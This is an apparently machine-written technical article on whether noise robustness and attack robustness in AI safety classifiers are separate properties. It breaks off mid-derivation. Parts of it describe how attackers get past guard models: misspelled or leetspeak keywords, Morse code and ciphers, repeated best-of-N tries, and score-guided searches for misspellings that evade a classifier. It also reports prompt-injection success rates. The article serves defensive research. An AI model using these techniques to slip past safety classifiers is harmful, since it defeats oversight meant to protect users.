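# Noise Robustness and Attack Robustness in Safety Classifiers: One Category or Two?

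## What are noise robustness and attack robustness in a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a model that labels messages to or from an AI system as safe or unsafe. Companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots to catch requests for dangerous help and answers that would provide it. Noise robustness is a classifier's ability to still label a message correctly when it contains ordinary disturbances, such as typos, scanning errors or dialect spelling. Attack robustness is its ability to still label a message correctly when someone has searched for wording that makes the classifier fail. Researchers have compared the two since at least 2015, at first in image classifiers, and have disagreed about whether they are one problem or two.

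### How a safety classifier works

Most safety classifiers work in two steps. The model computes a score for the message, usually between 0 and 1, and a simple rule compares the score with a threshold. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, write this out for a common design. A neural network turns the whole message into a list of numbers, h. The last layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

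score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The classifier labels a message "unsafe" if its score exceeds the threshold τ. Because the sigmoid rises whenever z rises, the threshold sets a flat boundary between "safe" and "unsafe" in the space of possible h. The boundary is far from flat in the space of messages, because the network that turns messages into h is large and highly non-linear.

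A guard model is a language model fine-tuned or prompted to act as the classifier, and it produces its score differently. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential one, built at Meta. Its prompt contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if unsafe, adds a line naming the categories. The probability of that first word is the score. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for local language use, notes that such models come with a fixed threshold, and that using a different one requires recovering the probability from the model's output. The Llama Guard series accounted for 87% of guard-model downloads from the public repository Hugging Face in February 2025, according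 to *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025).

The threshold is a choice. The system in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for Bangla-language chatbots, refuses a message if its unsafe score reaches 0.43. It sends a message to review if the likeliest label has a probability of 0.55 or less, and lets the rest through. An alternative setting lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 to catch more unsafe messages. The standard setting lets through a message that scores 0.40 for "unsafe" and 0.58 for "safe", but the alternative setting refuses it, even though the message and the model are the same.

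A classifier can err in two directions. A false negative is a harmful message that it labels safe; a false positive is a harmless message that it labels unsafe. Write y = 1 for a harmful message and y = 0 for a harmless one, and f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to message x, again with 1 for unsafe. Then, in the notation of *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026):

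false negative rate = P(f(x) = 0 | y = 1)

false positive rate = P(f(x) = 1 | y = 0)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A classifier with a false negative rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1% lets 5 harmful messages through and blocks 99 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for blocking can only reduce the number of harmful messages let through and increase the number of harmless ones blocked. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, notes that false negatives expose users to unsafe content and false positives block legitimate use.

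Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such trade-off in a deployed system. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic later wrote more detailed rules for the classifier and retrained it, and the number of questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. It also said the classifier must resist deliberate attempts to bypass it, which requires more research and testing beyond the work on false positives and false negatives.

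A safety classifier can screen what the user types, what the chatbot answers, or both. OpenAI's moderation guide for developers describes a service that does both. It returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Even a refusal can set off the flag if it discusses harmful content. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a lightweight check on the chatbot's internal activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. OpenAI attached classifiers to two of its GPT-5.6 models that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. The classifier is also rarely the only safeguard. In September 2026, OpenAI listed it between the refusals it trains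 into its models and offline abuse detection.

Whether a classifier reads the user's input or the chatbot's output matters for robustness. Users make typos, and an attacker can choose every character of the input. A chatbot seldom misspells words, but it can phrase the same answer in many ways, and an attacker can influence that phrasing only indirectly.

### A typo, a paraphrase and a searched alteration

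A harmless question such as "How do I keep bread fresh for a week?" might reach the classifier in three other forms.

- "How do I keep braed fresh for a week?" The user typed too fast.
- "What stops a loaf from going stale for seven days?" This is a paraphrase, a rewording that keeps the meaning.
- "How do I keep bread frwsh for a week?" Somebody ran several hundred misspellings through the classifier and kept this one, because it pushed the score over the threshold.

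The correct label is "safe" in every case, so an error here would be a false positive. The same changes to a harmful message could produce a false negative, which is what an attacker usually wants. The alteration found by search looks just like a typo but differs in how it was produced.

Real test sets contain sentences similar to these. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn et al., 2025) adds errors throughout a Polish sentence in which a chatbot says it has no knowledge of illegal hacking, changing "językowy" (linguistic) to "jzeykowy", for example. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of paraphrase, scored on a scale where 1 means safe and anything under 0.5 counts as unsafe. The refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, so the guard model labelled a polite refusal as unsafe.

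Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Krasnodębska and colleagues introduced random typos to resemble the noise in human writing, yet they call the resulting test set adversarial. Bassani and Sanchez classify typos as "mutations" and reserve "attacks" for methods that add content meant to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) complain in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that work on images has often used "robustness" to mean only robustness to attack. Comparing results therefore requires checking what each study measured, whatever name it used.

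### Two measurements of one error set

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines both noise robustness and attack robustness in terms of the error set E, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. For a safety classifier, E consists of false negatives and false positives, and moving the threshold shrinks one group while enlarging the other.

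Noise robustness requires a distribution of disturbed inputs, q. A draw from q is an ordinary input with some random disturbance applied to it. Then:

noise robustness = P(x ∉ E), with x drawn from q

Noise robustness is the probability that a randomly disturbed input falls outside the error set, the inputs the classifier gets wrong. One minus this probability is the average-case error. Both depend on q, the distribution of disturbances, so q must be specified. Krasnodębska and colleagues drew a number between 1 and 20 for each sentence, then applied that many errors of random types at random positions. Milder noise would probably have given the same classifiers better results.

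Attack robustness starts from clean inputs, which follow a distribution p, and from a measure of distance between inputs. Write d(x, E) for the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, and ε for the largest change that the attacker may make. Then:

attack robustness = P(d(x, E) > ε), with x drawn from p

Attack robustness is the probability that a clean input lies further than ε from any input the classifier mislabels. One minus this probability is the worst-case error, the share of clean inputs for which at least one change of size ε or less leads to a wrong label.

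Both formulas describe the same set E. Noise robustness depends on how often samples from q land in E, while attack robustness depends on the nearest point in E, even if E has very little volume around that point.

Two classifiers can have the same average-case error and very different worst-case errors. A message of 30 letters has 750 variants with exactly one wrong letter, since each letter has 25 possible replacements. Take 100 such messages, all of which the classifier labels correctly when unaltered, and let q pick one variant of each at random. If the classifier gets 3 of the 750 variants wrong for every message, the average-case error is 0.4% and the worst-case error is 100%, because every message has at least one variant that the classifier gets wrong. If it instead gets 300 variants of a single message wrong and none of the variants of the other 99, the average-case error is still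 0.4%, but the worst-case error is only 1%.

Some definitions fall between noise robustness and attack robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) counts an input as robust if at most a share ρ of the possible changes cause an error. If ρ is 1%, a message with 750 variants passes when 3 of them are misclassified and fails when 300 are. The smaller ρ is, the closer the requirement comes to the worst case. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) instead measures both properties by the size of a change. It compares the smallest change that alters an input's label with the amount of random noise needed to make the label likely to change, and averages each over all inputs.

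Some robustness measures track consistency rather than correctness. Along with accuracy on disturbed images, Hendrycks and Dietterich use the probability that a slightly disturbed image gets the same label as the original, whether or not that label is correct. Pinneri and Louizos's label flip rate is the share of responses whose label changes under at least one paraphrase. A classifier that called everything safe would score perfectly on both measures, so consistency figures should be reported with an error rate.

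Two assumptions behind these definitions hold better for images than for text. Ford and colleagues assume that the disturbance leaves the correct label unchanged. A photograph of a dog with faint speckles is still a photograph of a dog, but changing one letter turns "the mushrooms are not safe to eat" into "the mushrooms are now safe to eat". The second assumption is that distance is a meaningful measure of how much an input has changed. In images, ε can be the largest permitted change to any pixel, and a small ε guarantees that a person will hardly see the difference. Kezins and colleagues point out that text has no comparable measure, because a tiny edit may reverse the meaning and a complete rewrite may preserve it.

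For a safety classifier, a list A(x) of allowed variants of x usually has to replace ε. The list might contain every version of x with one typo per keyword, or every paraphrase that a human judge accepts as equivalent. The worst-case error is then the probability that at least one member of A(x) lies in E. It depends on the choice of A, just as noise robustness depends on the choice of q. It is also hard to establish, because the list of paraphrases is endless and testers try only some of them. Kezins and colleagues stress that a failed search shows only that the attacks testers tried did not work.

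### Four meanings of "separate"

Whether noise robustness and attack robustness are separate depends on four questions, which may have different answers. The following sections cover them in turn.

Noise robustness and attack robustness have different definitions in the formulas above, since one is a volume and the other a distance. Quantities with different definitions can still determine each other, as the radius and area of a circle do. How tightly the volume of E constrains the distance to its nearest point depends on the shape of E.

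Noise robustness and attack robustness may be separate in the statistical sense, meaning uncorrelated across models. Researchers can test this by measuring both in many classifiers and checking whether those that do well on one also do well on the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) examines this question in image classifiers. A correlation could come from a common cause, such as more training data, in which case it would be a poor guide to whether working on one property alone also improves the other.

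Training that improves noise robustness may leave attack robustness unchanged, and vice versa. Ford and colleagues instead expect improving one to improve the other, at least for some kinds of noise. Pinneri and Louizos call robustness to natural variation in language a prerequisite for resisting targeted attacks. If they are right, a guard model can't be secure unless it also handles paraphrases well, though that might not be enough.

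Finally, they may be separate as evidence, in that passing one test may not show how the classifier would do on the other. This is the sense that matters to whoever has to approve a classifier for use, and the inference may hold in only one direction. If no one-letter variant of any message lies in E, random one-letter typos cannot cause an error either. But a low error rate on random typos does not guarantee a low one under attack, since an average-case error of 0.4% was compatible with a worst-case error of 1% and of 100%. Inferring noise robustness from attack robustness also works only where the noise stays within the changes that the attack test covered. A guarantee against every one-letter change does not cover a bad scan that garbles ten letters at once.

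## Does a typo become an attack when someone chooses it?

The misspelling "frwsh" in the question about bread could be a slip or the result of a deliberate search, and the classifier computes the same score either way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, hold that only the second is an attack. They use the definition of an adversarial example, the usual research term for an attack input, as an input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". An adversary must have supplied the input, but it need not be special in any other way. Much of the earlier work on images used a narrower definition, which required a small change to an image that the classifier otherwise labels correctly.

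By this definition, a typo does become an attack when someone chooses it to fool the classifier, so nobody can tell an attack from noise by inspecting the message alone. But an attacker can make a given input far more common. Someone who knows that a particular misspelling gets past the classifier can send it every time, even if perhaps only one typist in a million would write it by accident.

### What an attacker may change

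Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
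| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spam email that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A person who wants a chatbot to answer a forbidden request has to word it so that it gets past the safety classifier but the chatbot still understands it. Usually no human reads the request, so the wording can look odd as long as the content is right. If the person needs one exact request answered, any change must preserve its content. If any request for the same information will do, they can write a new one from scratch. Typos, abbreviations, dialect spellings and paraphrases are available in both cases. Bassani and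 Sanchez note that most language models can understand prompts with typos or disguised keywords, so the attacker loses little by using them.

Email spam is an older example. Gilmer and colleagues describe spammers who deliberately misspelled words that filters associated with spam, and researchers who built a filter to withstand this. They also describe the "test set attack", in which an attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. Any classifier that makes ordinary errors is vulnerable to it, and they conclude that a defence which increases those errors should be presumed to make a system less secure. On this view, dealing with ordinary errors is part of security work, because an attacker can use any of them.

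### Inputs that only a search would find

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this argument in the same paper. Goodfellow argues that the volume of a classifier's errors is mostly irrelevant to security. It matters more whether the errors are easy to find, whether they work repeatedly, and whether different models share them. Goodfellow's example is a method that uses an image classifier's internals to compute which way to nudge each pixel. Most undefended classifiers get the resulting images wrong, even though these images occupy zero volume in the space of all images and random noise has no chance of landing on one.

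In text, Bassani and Sanchez test an attack that uses a guard model's internals to assemble a string of characters, which the attacker then adds to the prompt. A typist, scanner or dialect would be very unlikely to produce that string. An attacker can therefore use any typo, as well as many changes that could never have been typos. Gilmer and colleagues accept that random changes have been found to affect a model's output less than changes chosen by search, and that training on random changes also has less effect.

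Their discussion of who moves first suggests a way to distinguish noise from attacks. If an attacker's procedure does not depend on the defender's classifier, it defines a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can sample from it, measure the error rate and retrain. If the procedure does depend on the classifier, the inputs change whenever the classifier does, so there is no fixed distribution to sample from.

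For measurement, whether someone checks which misspellings work is a more useful distinction than whether they intend harm. Suppose someone misspells every keyword in a harmful request without checking whether this gets past the classifier. The intent is hostile, but the misspellings follow a distribution q that a tester can imitate, so noise robustness under q adequately describes how well the classifier will perform. It no longer does once the person starts checking which misspellings work.

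### Inconsistent labels

Existing test sets follow neither distinction consistently. Krasnodębska and colleagues were concerned about evasion when they built their Polish test set, and argue that a guard model should recognise a harmful request even if someone has deliberately replaced a letter with a digit. But they inserted errors at random, without using a classifier to choose them, and made one altered version of each of the 900 test items. The test set they call adversarial therefore measures average-case error.

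The study reports macro F1, a score that reflects both missed harmful messages and false alarms, with 1 as the best value. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 0.840 on the clean text to 0.753 on the altered text. GPT-4.1, a much larger general-purpose model prompted without examples or category definitions, fell from 0.812 to 0.559. HerBERT, a small Polish language model fine-tuned on the study's own data, fell only from 0.927 to 0.913. That is good evidence that HerBERT handles messy Polish, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand an attacker, who could try a second set of errors if the first one failed.

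Bassani and Sanchez make the opposite labelling error. Their "mutations" include typos, but also leetspeak (replacing letters with similar-looking characters), Morse code and other ciphers, and euphemisms that they wrote by hand. People who write to a chatbot in Morse code do so deliberately, and Bassani and Sanchez themselves describe disguising keywords as a common way to evade moderation. By Gilmer and colleagues' definition, such a message is an attack when someone sends it to get past the filter. Bassani and Sanchez also report how often at least one of five typo variants gets an unsafe prompt past each guard model. For most of the models, this rate is higher than the rate for any single variant. The two rates use the same typos and differ only in that the first assumes an attacker who picks the best variant.

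### How selection turns noise into an attack

The effect of picking the best can be calculated. Let p be the probability that the classifier mislabels a random variant of a particular message. If the variants are independent draws, the probability that it labels all k of them correctly is (1 − p)^k, so:

probability of at least one error in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaged over all messages, this is the best-of-k failure rate. With k = 1, it equals the average-case error. As k grows, it approaches the share of messages for which p is above zero, which is the worst-case error over all the variants the random process can produce. Noise robustness and robustness to this kind of attack are thus two ends of one scale, which is the attacker's number of tries.

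Most safety classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an identical message and has to change the wording. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next.

The two classifiers described earlier had the same average-case error of 0.4% on 100 messages. One gets 3 of the 750 variants of every message wrong, so an attacker who tries random variants of one message has an even chance of success after 173 tries and a 98% chance after 1,000. The other gets 300 variants of a single message wrong and makes no other errors, so ten random tries almost always succeed on that message, but no number of tries will succeed on the other 99.

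The average-case error alone therefore cannot predict the best-of-k failure rate. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens as p increases. For any curve of this shape, Jensen's inequality states that the average of the curve's values is no higher than its value at the average p:

average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k ≤ 1 − (1 − average p)^k

Here p_i is the probability for message i. For two or more tries, the two sides are equal only if every message has the same p_i. Suppose half of a set of harmful prompts never get past the classifier, and the other half get past it on 20% of tries. The average is 10% per try. If every prompt had that probability, at least one of 20 tries would succeed for 88% of them. The actual figure is 49%, because at least one try succeeds for almost all of the vulnerable prompts and for none of the rest.

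Measurements of real systems show a gap of this kind. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which tested an older Anthropic model against instructions hidden in the text it was given. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Differences in difficulty between the test cases would explain the shortfall, but so could repeated attempts that were too similar to be independent.

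Low success on the first try can still be misleading. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which found that repeated random variation of a prompt is enough to defeat the safeguards of advanced chatbots. Gilmer and colleagues found something similar in an image classifier for handwritten digits, whose defence against small pixel changes had survived many attempts to break it. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle and repeated this until the classifier made a mistake, which took a median of six tries.

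The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the system. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload, which would limit that account to one try. Someone who runs their own copy of a public guard model can make as many tries as their computer can handle.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A tester who wants to know what 10,000 tries would achieve can seldom run that many on every prompt, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from a few. This is difficult for prompts with a very small p, the chance of failure on a single try. After 1,000 tries, a prompt with p = 1% has almost certainly failed at least once, but one with p = 0.01% has had only about a 10% chance of doing so. As testing continues, the prompts that have not yet failed are increasingly those with a small p, so new failures appear more slowly.

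Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the consequences using data on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the probability of resisting every try shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The share of prompts that still resist shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of tries, provided enough prompts have a p close to zero. Llama 3 8B, a small model, lacked these very resistant prompts. Attackers broke through on every prompt within the allotted tries, and the model's overall failure rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

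A forecast therefore has to estimate how p varies between prompts as well as its average. Feng and colleagues do so by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each prompt. One parameter, α, determines how fast the attacker makes progress. For large numbers of tries, going from n to N multiplies the share of prompts with no successful attack yet by (n/N)^α. With α = 0.3, ten times as many tries roughly halves that share, for example from 40% after 100 tries to about 20% after 1,000. Using 100 tries per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

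They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often than another method on the first try, but more often by the fifteenth. The ranking of two safety classifiers could change in the same way. A test set with one random variant per message, like the Polish one, may therefore give a better score to the classifier that does worse against a persistent attacker.

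Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a similar model but run more of their tests on prompts that have rarely or never failed. They do this because a hard prompt's exact failure probability greatly affects the result after hundreds of tries, while it makes almost no difference whether an easy prompt fails 25% or 75% of the time. Their forecasts were closer to records of 10,000 tries per prompt than forecasts from earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

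A deployed system also receives many different messages, most of them only once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst of these from a small sample. They estimate each test query's probability of producing a harmful answer, take the ten highest probabilities, and extend the trend to rarer and more dangerous queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries follow the same distribution as real ones, and the result can depend heavily on which queries are sampled.

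Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a very small probability of a harmful answer can also be estimated for a single query. Taking only one answer per query can miss this risk. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they took one answer to each, but gave at least one to 74% when they took 10,000. To avoid collecting so many answers, they alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as one thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that rewording a query with no hostile purpose could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an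 estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

Researchers developed these methods for language models that answer prompts. The best-of-k formula requires only a yes-or-no outcome and a fixed way of generating tries, so the forecasts for repeated tries should also apply to a safety classifier that receives random variants of a message.

They do not carry over to a guided search. Kazdan and colleagues assume that p stays the same from one try to the next, and state that this excludes methods in which an attacker learns from earlier tries. A message of 30 letters has 271,875 variants with exactly two wrong letters. Suppose the classifier misclassifies just one of these and none of the variants with a single wrong letter. An attacker who picks two-letter variants at random has about a 0.5% chance of finding it in 1,475 tries. An attacker who can see the classifier's scores could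 test all 750 one-letter variants, keep the one that moves the score furthest, and then test the 725 ways of changing a second letter. If that first change is one of the two in the misclassified variant, the search will find it within the same 1,475 tries.

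## Does a classifier that errs under random noise have to be open to attack?

A classifier can have a tiny error rate under random noise and still have an error close by, as in the two-letter example. It seems safer to infer that if random noise does cause errors, some of them should be close enough for an attacker to use. How close depends on the shape of the error set. Researchers have worked this out mainly for images, where a pixel value can change by any amount, and only part of the result applies to text.

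### Why random noise mostly misses the nearest error

An image with n pixel values is a point in a space with n dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so n is 3,072. Suppose the boundary between correct and incorrect labels is flat and the image lies at distance r from it. The shortest path across the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the worst-case change has length r.

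A random direction is mostly parallel to the boundary. If a step has length 1, the squares of its n components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. The component pointing straight at the boundary is therefore typically about 1/√n. A random step has to be about √n times as long as the worst-case step to cross the boundary, or 55 times for an image of this size.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this holds with high probability, up to constant factors, and extended the result to nearly flat boundaries. Their flatness condition is strict, requiring that a ball with a radius of more than 5n times r can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. For the small colour image, that radius is over 15,000 times r.

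Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can use only m of the n possible directions, picked at random, but can choose the best change within them. This attacker needs a change about √(n/m) times r, the length of the worst-case change, so with 1% of the directions the change has to be only about ten times as long. In their tests on four image networks, with 1,000 images for each and m as low as 1% of n, the average result was always within 10% of the prediction. Restricting an attacker to a small part of the possible changes therefore protects a classifier much less than making the changes random.

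### From an error rate to a distance

A classifier with a nearly flat boundary can thus tolerate a lot of noise but only very small attacks. Ford and colleagues asked what follows when noise does cause errors. Let σ now be the standard deviation of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise added independently to every pixel value, and let μ be the share of an image's noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong.

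If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy copy is misclassified when this number exceeds D. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Then:

μ = Φ(−D/σ)

Solving for the distance gives:

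D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues consider an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is σ√n from the original, or 5.54 for an image with n = 3,072 pixel values. Random changes of that length cause an error 1% of the time, while a chosen change less than a twentieth as long always causes one. This gap between noise and attack comes from the number of dimensions. With only three pixel values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

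By the same formula, doubling D to 0.47 at the same noise level requires the error rate to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. A test with a few thousand noisy copies would be too small to show whether a classifier had achieved this.

### What holds for a boundary of any shape

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but part of the result survives without that assumption. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, applies to any error set that contains a share μ of the noisy copies, where μ is below one half:

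median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The bound is exact when the boundary is flat, so no other shape keeps noisy images further from errors at the same error rate. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, regardless of how the network works internally.

The inequality applies to noisy copies, but an attacker on an image classifier usually starts from the clean image. A classifier could label everything within 5.71 of a clean image correctly and everything further away incorrectly. With 3,072 values and σ = 0.1, almost all noisy copies lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from the clean image, and about 1% lie beyond 5.71 and are misclassified. Half of the noisy copies are within 0.17 of an error, as the theorem requires. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far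 as the flat formula predicts. Errors under noise therefore do not logically imply that a clean image is open to small attacks.

A theorem about clean images needs an assumption about how those images are distributed. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assume "concentration of measure", meaning that almost all inputs lie close to any set that contains a non-negligible share of them. Under this assumption, if a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, almost every input is close to one that it gets wrong.

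Real images do not seem to meet the usual assumptions behind such theorems. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the space of possible images each class occupies in three collections of seed, food and AI-generated images. The share shrank exponentially or faster as the resolution rose. With these measurements, one well-known theorem gives a negative lower bound on the probability of a nearby error, which guarantees nothing. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had already concluded from real datasets that concentration cannot be the only cause of vulnerability to attack.

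Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution increased. For one undefended model, the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total length of the change roughly doubled, though the change became much harder to see. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this is due to the data or the networks.

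### How closely image classifiers follow the flat prediction

No theorem answers this question for clean images, so Ford and colleagues tested it experimentally. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error by following the classifier's gradients, the directions in which its scores change fastest. If the decision boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ away. The measured distance was close to this for most images in both CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, with errors farther away than expected. The search can miss nearer errors, so the true distances may be shorter than those measured.

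For a single image, the calculated distance to the nearest error can agree only roughly with the distance found by search. In a test on a photograph of a panda, the ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The flat formula puts the nearest such error at 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, because the image was much closer to being labelled an indri, a kind of lemur.

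A high average error rate could also come from a few images with very high error rates, with the rest safe. Ford and colleagues checked this with a network trained on noise of σ = 0.1. At that noise level, about 40% of the test images still had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. For images with that error rate, the flat formula predicts an error within a distance of 0.31.

In five networks, the distance from a noisy image to the nearest error was already close to the isoperimetric limit, the largest distance that the error rate allows. For these networks, errors can be moved much further from noisy images only by reducing the error rate under noise, which adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did.

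Their exception is a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial training had made it more resistant to small changes in every pixel but less accurate under random noise. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random black pixels were added, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which cancels any change too small to push a pixel past the cut-off but lets larger noise flip many pixels completely. Its boundary is far from flat.

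More recent measurements support the view that errors form large regions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and searched for the nearest boundary point around each. They then repeated the search in successive perpendicular directions, up to 50 per image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, which counts against the older idea that attack inputs are isolated points scattered among correctly labelled ones.

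They also measured the boundary's curvature. It curved more along the directions found by attack than along random ones, and in ordinarily trained networks it tended to curve away from the image. Less of the space around the image is then misclassified than with a flat boundary at the same distance, so noise causes fewer errors. Applying the flat-boundary formula to the noise error rate will therefore overestimate the distance to the nearest error. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

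### A guarantee from a majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used noise robustness to prove attack robustness. Their method, randomized smoothing, makes many noisy copies of an image, has a classifier label each one, and returns the most common label. Suppose that the classifier gives one label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half. Then no change to the image shorter than R can alter the outcome of the vote:

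R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

An attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. To win the vote, the attacker needs more than half of the shifted cloud to fall where the classifier gives another label. Before the shift, that region holds a share 1 − p of the cloud. Of all regions with this share, the one that gains most from the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to it. For a shift of length s, the original label's share then drops to:

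Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

This stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.23, the same as in Ford and colleagues' example. The two calculations give the same distance because both use a flat boundary, which is the best shape for keeping noisy images away from errors and the worst shape for the vote.

The guarantee applies only to the vote. The classifier that produces the individual votes may still misclassify the clean image, or an image very close to it, because errors with almost no volume, such as Goodfellow's zero-volume errors, hardly affect the share p. Training on noise does not necessarily remove these errors. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which random changes during training improved average-case robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

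The vote also takes a lot of computation, and its guarantees are modest. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct label for 49% of images against changes of length 0.5, and for 12% against changes of length 3. A change of length 1 can alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

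### Counting edits in a message

A safety classifier's flat boundary lies in the space of its internal representation h, but typists and attackers can only change whole characters, so the Gaussian formulas have no direct equivalent for text. The MNIST network is a reason for caution here, because treating pixels as black or white made its inputs almost as discrete as letters.

A weaker result holds if distance means the number of characters replaced. Suppose noise alters each of a message's n characters independently. Let K be the fewest further replacements needed to turn the noisy message into one that the classifier gets wrong. K is zero if the classifier already gets the noisy message wrong, which happens with probability μ. Replacing one character changes K by at most 1.

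McDiarmid's inequality applies to any quantity of this kind. It limits the probability that K falls b or more below its mean, a:

P(K ≤ a − b) ≤ e^(−2b²/n)

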